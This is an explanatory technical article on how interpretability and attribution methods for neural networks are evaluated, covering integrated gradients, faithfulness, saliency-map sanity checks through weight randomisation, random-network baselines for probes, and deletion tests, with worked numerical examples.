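# Testing interpretability methods on neural networks that nobody understands

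## What it takes to check an explanation of an opaque network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of learned numbers, called weights, instead of written rules. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. These intermediate results, which change from input to input, are called activations. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Engineers choose the algorithm and the data, but nobody writes the procedure that the network ends up using. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what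 they learn."

Interpretability research tries to recover all or part of that procedure. Much of the work concerns attribution methods, which score each input feature (a pixel, a word) for its contribution to a model's output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, which is bright where the scores are high. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, but producing a map is much easier than finding out whether it is correct.

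Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bird", and there are two saliency maps for that prediction, one bright on the bird and the other on the branches behind it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) uses a bird image with two maps to show why a viewer can't tell by looking which map is accurate or whether the classifier is sound. The bird map may accurately describe a sound classifier, or wrongly describe one that relies on branches. The branch map may accurately describe a flawed classifier, or wrongly describe a sound one. The label is "bird" in all four cases, and a viewer who trusts whichever map looks sensible will be right about both the classifier and the map in only one of them.

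Explanation methods often disagree in this way. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six popular methods and found that 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into such disagreement in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a median rank correlation below 0.5 between different methods' explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order.

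A bird classifier's weights specify completely and exactly what it computes, but no one can read millions of numbers as a reason. "It recognises birds by their beaks" is easy to read but leaves out nearly everything. An explanation has to be simpler than the weights and more detailed than that sentence, and checking it requires something besides the weights to compare it with.

### Three attributions worked by hand

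Write F for the function that the network computes and x for the input, with features x₁, x₂ and so on. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly:

∂F/∂xᵢ

A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies this rate by the feature's value:

xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Both give zero wherever the output has levelled off, even if the feature did a great deal to bring it to that level. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to get round this. Their method starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information (a black image, for instance), and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

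IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

A function with two inputs is enough to see how the formulas come apart. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + x₂/4

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The part with x₁ is an example from Sundararajan and colleagues; the second input is there for comparison. The output rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1 and then stays flat, while x₂ adds a quarter of its value throughout. At the input (2, 2) the output is 1.5, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0.

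At (2, 2) a small change in x₁ has no effect, so its gradient is 0. The gradient for x₂ is 0.25. Multiplying each by the input value of 2 gives 0 and 0.5. For integrated gradients, the path from the baseline is (2α, 2α). The gradient for x₁ is 1 for the first half of the path, where 2α < 1, and 0 after that. Its integral is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The gradient for x₂ is 0.25 along the whole path, so its attribution is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

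| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient gives credit only to x₂. Integrated gradients gives x₁ twice as much credit as x₂ when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives x₁ none when the baseline is (1, 0), where the output has already flattened. These results differ even though the function is fully known, because each row correctly answers a different question, such as what a small change in an input would do or how to divide up the difference in output from a chosen baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes the same claim about popular methods in general, that they differ mainly in how they measure an effect and less in how well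 they measure it.

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to narrow the choice with axioms. One of them, sensitivity, requires a feature to get a non-zero score if changing that feature alone from its baseline value to its input value changes the output, and the gradient fails this requirement. Another, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. But more than one method can satisfy the same axioms. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, the smaller input. The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, switches the features from baseline to real value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each feature causes. It gives each input one half. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan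 and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one.

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices that a method may involve: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to follow, which neighbourhood of inputs to sample, and which quantity to conserve while passing scores back through the layers. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

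Checking an explanation against a ground truth, an independently known correct answer, first requires an exact definition of the thing sought. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) states that if the quantity called "explanation" is ambiguous, nobody can assess whether a technique computes it correctly. Methods that look inside the network face the same problem. A researcher looking for a network's representation of a car needs an exact account of what it means for activations to represent a car, and no one has a good one. Small networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) make better test cases because researchers look in them for Fourier components, which already had exact mathematical definitions. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether explanations of large networks have an objective ground truth at all.

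### Faithful and plausible explanations

People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that this confuses plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model does. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

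Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against human-provided correct answers, since a good method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model, as long as its appearance correlates with the model's accuracy. Improved user performance is therefore limited evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give a contrived example, a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would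 not show how the model reached its predictions.

### Two kinds of ground truth

An obvious remedy is to build a dataset in which the right answer is known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes knowing which features determine the label in the data (data-level ground truth) from knowing which features or components the trained model actually uses (model-level ground truth). Only model-level ground truth can show that an explanation is faithful, and it is much harder to get.

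A model can be highly accurate without relying on the information a person would use. *AttributionLab* (2023) stresses that even a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset may not have learned the true labelling process, and therefore designs the network as well as the data. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), Ju, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on a multiple-choice reading test, where it reached 65.7% accuracy, and then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases, so for most items it did not need the question that a person would need. An attribution method that gave the question a low score could well be faithful to the model, even though the score would look absurd to a human annotator. Conversely, a model can benefit from a feature that has no statistical association with the label. *Explainable AI needs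 formalization* (2024) discusses such features, called suppressor variables, at length.

The two standards call for different formulas. Suppose a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and both average 0. Take the input (1, 1). One version of the Shapley method fills in an absent feature with values drawn independently of the others. It gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, which is true to the model. Another version fills in the absent feature based on the ones that are present. Since either feature then reveals the other, each gets a score of one half, which is true to the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is better in general, and a different one does better in each of their two examples, from credit risk and biological discovery. But for someone who wants to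 know what a network is doing, a score of one half for a feature it ignores is an error.

### Evaluation with experts, with lay people and with nobody

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they have to do, and many later reviews have kept this scheme.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations to do a real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher measures whether they make fewer errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help. This kind of evaluation is expensive, but it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose. It assumes that better work reflects a better explanation. The example of the highlighted punctuation marks casts doubt on that assumption when the aim is faithfulness.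 Even so, a branch of research that Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability relies on practical proxy tasks.

Human-grounded evaluation uses people but gives them a simplified task, so that lay volunteers can take part. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say how the input would have to change to change the output. This assumes that the simplified task keeps the essence of the real one. Choosing the better explanation measures plausibility, whereas a prediction of the model's output can be wrong no matter what the volunteer thought of the explanation.

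Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It scores explanations with a formula that serves as a proxy for the quality of interest. For example, the number of features in an explanation might be a proxy for how easy it is to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks that quality, but researchers have often skipped that step. Proxies take little effort to use, and their number has grown. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on this type of evaluation and sorted their metrics into 41 groups.

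Experiments with people could in principle validate a proxy for understandability, but not one for faithfulness, because people do not know how the network reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness instead rely on one of three assumptions. Some tests assume that two models reason in the same way if they make the same predictions. Others assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if it makes similar decisions on them. Tests that delete parts of the input assume that some parts matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. All three assumptions are doubtful. Ju and colleagues object to the second on the grounds that a shared label is very weak evidence of shared reasoning, since a two-class classifier that reasoned at random would still repeat its answer half the time.

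Scores meant to measure an explanation's faithfulness can contradict each other. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, trained a network on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs and ranked three attribution methods with several such scores. The plain gradient came first on one and last on another. Without a ground truth, nobody can say which score is valid, so Hedström and colleagues suggest checking reliability instead. A score should barely change when a researcher slightly alters the input or the network, and it should change a lot when the researcher scrambles either one. A score that passes these checks may still measure something other than faithfulness.

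### Four forms of circular evaluation

Many of these difficulties are cases of circular evaluation, in which the result depends on another opaque model or on the kind of unverified assumption about the network that the explanation was meant to settle. Circular evaluation takes at least four forms.

Checking an explanation may rely on the network's output for inputs it was not trained for. For instance, a researcher blanks out the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and takes a fall in the classifier's score as proof that those pixels mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the score may fall only because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. They could not think of an empirical test that would show whether the altered data, the model or the attribution method was at fault.

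Some tests use an assumption about what the network learned as the reference answer. For example, a researcher pastes an object into the training images, makes the label depend on it, and marks down any saliency map that is bright elsewhere. According to *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019), such tests assume that a network cannot learn irrelevant objects. That is a claim about the inside of the network, and the saliency map was supposed to provide evidence for or against it.

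A test may score an explanation by the same objective used to build it. A method that rates each word by deleting it and measuring the change in output will tend to do well on a test that does the same. Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with three attribution methods on a classifier of film reviews. Leave-one-out, which deletes words, scored highest, at 0.541, when the test deleted words. Marg, which averages over likely replacements for a word, scored highest, at 0.391, when the test replaced them. HEDGE, which covers the surrounding words with a padding symbol, came last on both of these tests but first, at 0.978, when the test used padding. The classifier and the explanations were the same throughout, so the rankings reflected how closely each method resembled the test.

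Finally, a second opaque model may write or grade the explanation. For example, one language model may describe what part of a network does, and another may judge whether the description is good. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system, in which a language-model agent designs its own experiments on a network's components and revises its hypotheses. They found fundamental difficulties in evaluating the agent's explanations.

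A circular test can still be useful, as the history of the thermometer shows. Early thermometer makers needed to know which liquid expands evenly with temperature, but to find out they needed a thermometer they could already trust. Thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water could still disagree in between. Where mercury shows 50 degrees, alcohol shows 44 and water 26, according to a table from the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*, reproduced in NYU's lecture notes on the book. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agree with each other when their maker varies a detail, without asking which type was correct. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, reports that mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures,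 while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This gave physicists a provisional standard, though it did not prove the air thermometer right. They used the standard to improve their theories of heat, and later used those theories to correct the standard. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* presents it as a way to show that the circularity is not vicious. The reliability checks of Hedström and colleagues closely resemble Regnault's test. The comparison is limited, however, because Regnault could assume that a body has only one temperature at a time, whereas min(x₁, x₂) has at least two defensible attributions. Agreement alone is also a weak requirement, since thermometers stuck at 20 degrees agree perfectly, and so would the maps of an attribution method that drew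 the same picture whatever the network had learned.

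## Randomising the network to see whether the saliency map changes

Researchers can test a saliency method by destroying what the network has learned and drawing the map again. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, and they trained a new network of the same design on shuffled labels. Each time, they compared the new network's saliency maps with the original network's maps of the same images. The tests assume only that a map which explains what a network learned should change when that learning is gone, so researchers can run them without knowing what a correct map looks like. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if a researcher trains a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the explanation stays the same, the explanation cannot have shown how scans relate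 to diagnoses.

### How the two tests run

Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down to the layer that receives the pixels, until no learned weights remain. They produced a new saliency map at every stage. The full cascade took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Layer-by-layer randomisation changes a single layer and leaves all the others as they were, which helps to show which layers a map depends on.

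The label test used small networks and two sets of simple pictures, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The researchers shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images. A network can only do this by memorising, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. Unlike a network with random weights, they had learned something, but it had nothing to do with what digits or clothes look like.

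To compare two maps, Adebayo and colleagues used four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders agree and about 0 if they are unrelated.
- The same correlation on absolute values ignores the sign, so a pixel that counts strongly against a label ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the maps by their average brightness, their contrast and how far they vary together.
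- The HOG measure (histogram of oriented gradients) summarises which way the edges run in each part of a map and correlates the summaries.

They also compared gradient maps with random noise to get a baseline for no similarity. The average score was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

### Which methods changed

The plain gradient and GradCAM changed substantially under both tests. GradCAM uses the grids in the last convolutional layer, which show where certain patterns occur in the image. It weights each grid by how strongly the class score depends on it, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values, which gives a coarse heat map.

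Guided Backprop failed the randomisation test. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, and people like it because its maps look clean. Those maps stayed nearly the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. So did the maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backprop map. When they gave completely random weights to a network that estimates children's age from X-rays of their bones, the Guided Backprop maps before and after were virtually indistinguishable. Under the label test, the Guided Backprop maps changed visibly, but they still highlighted most of the digit and would have looked reasonable to anyone who saw only them.

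Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. The edge detector's output closely resembled the Guided Backprop maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may take it as evidence that the network relied on the bird, even though the outline was already in the photograph.

A saliency map based on gradients can show an image's edges even if the network's weights are random. This happens in a very small network that slides one filter, a 3 × 3 grid of weights, across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel have an active ReLU. In an evenly coloured area, this pattern of active positions is the same around every pixel, so all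 the gradients are equal. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient.

### Why integrated gradients seemed not to change

Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the rank correlation between their absolute values and those of the original maps stayed high. But the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

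The reason is that both methods multiply by the input, which is the same before and after. Take a network that computes a weighted sum of four pixels, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each pixel the score wᵢxᵢ. If the image is (0, 0, 1, 2) and the trained weights are all 1, the scores are (0, 0, 1, 2). Now replace each weight by +1 or −1 at the toss of a coin. Four maps are equally likely:

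| Scores after randomisation | Rank correlation, absolute values | Rank correlation, signed |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, −1, 2) | 1 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 1, −2) | 1 | −1/3 |
| (0, 0, −1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

The signed correlation averages zero, while the correlation of absolute values is always 1. A heat map that shows only the strength of each score would look the same in all four cases.

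This had already caused a dispute. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed this result to the use of absolute values and the inclusion of black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and score zero for any network when the baseline is black. Without the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped to about 0.4. Two random vectors multiplied by the same image correlate at 0.42, so the image alone could account for the remaining correlation. With the signs restored, the correlation went to zero. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped to invent integrated gradients, argued that this experiment had failed to show the method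 is untrustworthy, but they did not claim that it is trustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published later that year, reports both versions of the correlation.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication by the input. On an Inception network, this roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation. They then tested a text classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model. Its integrated gradients scores changed completely after randomisation, with or without the multiplication. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers. A word's score is the sum of the contributions from those numbers, and the positive and negative contributions probably cancel. So the same method can look insensitive to randomisation on photographs but sensitive on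 text, partly because of how researchers turn its scores into something a person can read.

### What a pass and a failure mean

If a saliency map stays the same after the learned weights are replaced with random values, it does not depend on the learned weights, at least for the images tested. Such a map is useless for finding out what the network learned from its data or for debugging the network. It may still reflect the network's architecture, since even an untrained network responds to some patterns more than others.

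Passing these tests shows much less than failing them. A program could add up all of a network's weights, use the total to seed a random-number generator and fill the saliency map with the output. Changing one weight would then produce an entirely different map. When Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps made of Gaussian noise, the similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so this program would get close to the best possible score on both tests, even though a viewer could learn nothing about the prediction from its maps. Sarpong and Commey describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

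Even concluding that a method has failed the test requires assuming that the correct map for the trained network differs from the correct map for the randomised one. Two groups of critics challenged this assumption.

### Tasks on which both maps should look alike

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background, so a trained network uses the digit and a random network also responds to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a good method might therefore draw similar maps for both networks. They suspect the same of ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps.

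Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks without this problem. In one, they picked a random half of the MNIST digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. Finally, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a fixed group of five classes and ignore the other. This network was about 77% accurate.

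Guided Backprop passed the test each time. For the espresso and the baboon, its maps highlighted both pictures when the network was random, but only the espresso when the network was trained. An edge detector would have outlined both pictures for either network, so Guided Backprop cannot be just an edge detector.

Yona and Greenfeld present example maps without similarity scores, so readers have to judge the changes by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Still, the loss of one of two objects from a map is much easier to see than a slight difference in texture. The original finding still holds for ordinary photographs, where Guided Backprop's maps look the same for trained and random networks, but the experiments show that this similarity is partly due to the photographs. Both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed on the new tasks, which led Yona and Greenfeld to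 suspect that a carefully run test may be too weak to tell methods apart.

### What survives randomisation from the top

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided Backprop did badly when they randomised the network. But when they blurred the image regions each method ranked highest and measured the fall in the classifier's score, Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn.

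Part of their explanation is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a patch in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero, and the factor shrinks to C / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), which is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that no map with non-negative covariance can be expected to do better. The gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise. A low similarity score may therefore mean that a gradient map responded to the change in weights, or that it was noisy to begin with, and the score cannot separate the two.

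Randomising only the upper layers leaves the trained lower layers intact. The network then computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random upper ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel whatever g is, so a faithful map must give it a score near zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, an image classifier, and drew LRP maps. Grass and the surface of a lake still scored low, while the outline of a fish and a golfer's ball kept their scores.

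Strong activations also tend to survive randomisation of later layers. Suppose the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size, and the next layer's weights are random. By a theorem in the paper, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger group to a positive total. So areas that excite the lower layers will usually dominate the output of the random layers too.

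Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more of the signal because they have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the old ones, because much of the signal bypassed the random layer. A faithful saliency map should therefore change little in that case.

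Five of the six researchers had helped to invent LRP, which does poorly under randomisation, so they had a stake in the matter, as Sundararajan and Taly had in theirs. The blurring test they prefer also relies on how a network responds to altered images. Lower layers left intact cannot explain why Guided Backprop produced the same X-ray map for a network whose weights were all random. Their mathematical points still hold. They accept the test's basic principle but want researchers to use it only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

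### Repairs to the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix both problems in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their smooth version of the test averages the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of an image before the comparison, to remove noise. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that no trained layers remain beneath random ones. The gradient and other noisy methods looked worse under this version, while Guided Backprop's results hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

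Their efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how disordered each map is, using the entropy H of a histogram of its scores, and calculates the relative increase after complete randomisation:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

The weight-seeded noise map would score about zero here, because it is as disordered before randomisation as after it. But this repair assumes that a faithful map of a random network should be more disordered than a map of a trained one.

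The efficient version changed the rankings considerably and put Guided Backprop above the plain gradient. But it sometimes ranked GradCAM, or a variant of LRP, slightly below an attribution method that assigns scores at random. Hedström and colleagues also ran their earlier reliability checks on all three versions of the test. The repaired versions generally did better than the original, though none scored above 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Hedström and colleagues concluded that the maps from every method they had examined change at least somewhat when the network is randomised. If the test is only a yes-or-no check, as Binder and colleagues recommend, all of the methods pass, including Guided Backprop.

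Researchers still use the tests, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the maps from a new method, SplitLRP, barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper cites the test's known shortcomings and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports similarity scores at or near zero for GradCAM on three architectures, under both the original and smooth versions of the test. The paper attributes these scores, which would normally count as almost perfect, to the test's trouble with noise, and calls the metrics unsuitable for GradCAM.

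### The dead salmon and the random language model

Comparison with a random network also works for methods that analyse activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places examined. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 1,000 places that contain only noise will produce about 50 false positives.

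Méloux and colleagues got a similar result with an untrained BERT. They gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over the words of each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict sentiment from the activations, and it did better than chance on sentences it had not seen in training.

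They acknowledge that the comparison with the salmon is imperfect. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the salmon's apparent emotions, because its brain contained no information to find. The probe's success on unseen sentences suggests that the network's activations did contain information. A random network scrambles the words of a review without erasing them, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which is which. It would be a mistake to attribute the probe's success to BERT's training when it came from the input text and the probe's own training.

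Their remedy is a hypothesis test. A researcher runs the same method on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

For a probe, the score is its accuracy on held-out data. A small p-value means that random networks rarely score as well as the trained one. Méloux and colleagues used 20 random copies, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random copy matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

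Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks. For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, and a test with only 20 random copies could easily miss a modest effect, so the result does not show that training taught BERT nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers remained significant, and the effect shrank substantially. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model, Pythia-160m. For this task they randomised the layers but kept the learned numbers that represent each word, and the trained model's final layers still beat the random versions.

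What the test measures therefore depends on which parts of the network are randomised. If the comparison is with a wholly random network, a good result may come from anything that training changed, including the word representations. If the word representations stay fixed, a good result can only come from the layers above them.

Researchers have also found plausible structure in random networks with other tools, including sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Méloux and colleagues recommend random networks as a control for interpretability methods generally, but call correcting the errors this exposes "a very low bar". The deeper problem, in their view, is that a finding can beat every random copy and still be only one of several incompatible explanations that fit the trained network equally well. Comparison with random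 copies also cannot show whether the network uses a property that a probe finds in its activations.

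## Deleting the pixels a saliency map ranks highest

A saliency map that changes along with the network's weights may still highlight the wrong pixels. The deletion test can check for this by blanking out the highlighted pixels and measuring whether the class score falls. It doesn't require a known correct map, and papers that propose attribution methods often rely on it. Its weakness is that the damaged images differ from those the network was trained on, a problem researchers have spent a decade trying to work around.

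### How the deletion test works

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the usual procedure. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the squares by saliency. They replaced the top square with random colours and recorded the class score, then replaced the next one as well, and so on for 100 squares, or about 16% of the image. To sum up the results they used the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in the score:

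AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and L is the total number of replacements. With a good map, the score falls early, so the AOPC is large.

Take a photograph with just four squares, showing a beak, a wing, a branch and some sky. Suppose the network's score for "bird" is

f = 0.1 + 0.4 × beak + 0.3 × wing + 0.1 × branch

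where each part counts as 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is missing. The sky adds nothing. One map ranks the squares correctly, and another puts the branch and the sky on top:

| Order of deletion | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| beak, wing, branch, sky | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.54 |
| branch, sky, wing, beak | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.28 |

The insertion test instead starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked squares first, so a good map makes the score rise early. Another variant deletes the lowest-ranked squares first, so a good map keeps the score high for as long as possible.

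Samek and colleagues compared three methods on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. LRP, which all five of them had helped to invent, ranked first on all three. Gradient maps ranked last, and on one collection they did worse than a random order. The classifier had been trained on images from a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suspected that gradients are unreliable on unfamiliar images. The deletion test also makes images unfamiliar, because it replaces parts of them with squares of random colour.

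### Damage or lost evidence

The score may fall because of the damage itself. Suppose the random colours that replace the sky happen to resemble a kite and cut the "bird" score to a third. Deleting the sky first, then the beak, wing and branch, gives an AOPC of 0.61, while the correct order gives 0.55. The map that ranks the sky highest therefore scores higher, even though the sky played no part in the prediction for the intact photograph.

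Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of the intact ImageNet test photographs, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the useful information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

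In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this argument too weak. They say there is no doubt that a particular trained network's score fell because the features changed. How a differently trained network would respond is a separate question.

They object instead to the source of the network's response to a damaged input. Imagine a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To delete the word, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder that never occurs in the training data. Every attribution then depends on the model's output for the placeholder. Because no training example has shaped that output, it depends largely on the random starting weights and the designer's choices, but people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data.

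Hase and colleagues tested text classifiers with two common scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the words in the explanation are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, so lower is better. They trained some classifiers normally and others on a mixture of whole texts and texts with most words masked at random. Training on the mixture lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. The best comprehensiveness a random search found was up to 24 points lower for the classifiers trained on the mixture. So on ordinary classifiers, much of a high score can come from unfamiliar inputs and have little to do with the explanation.

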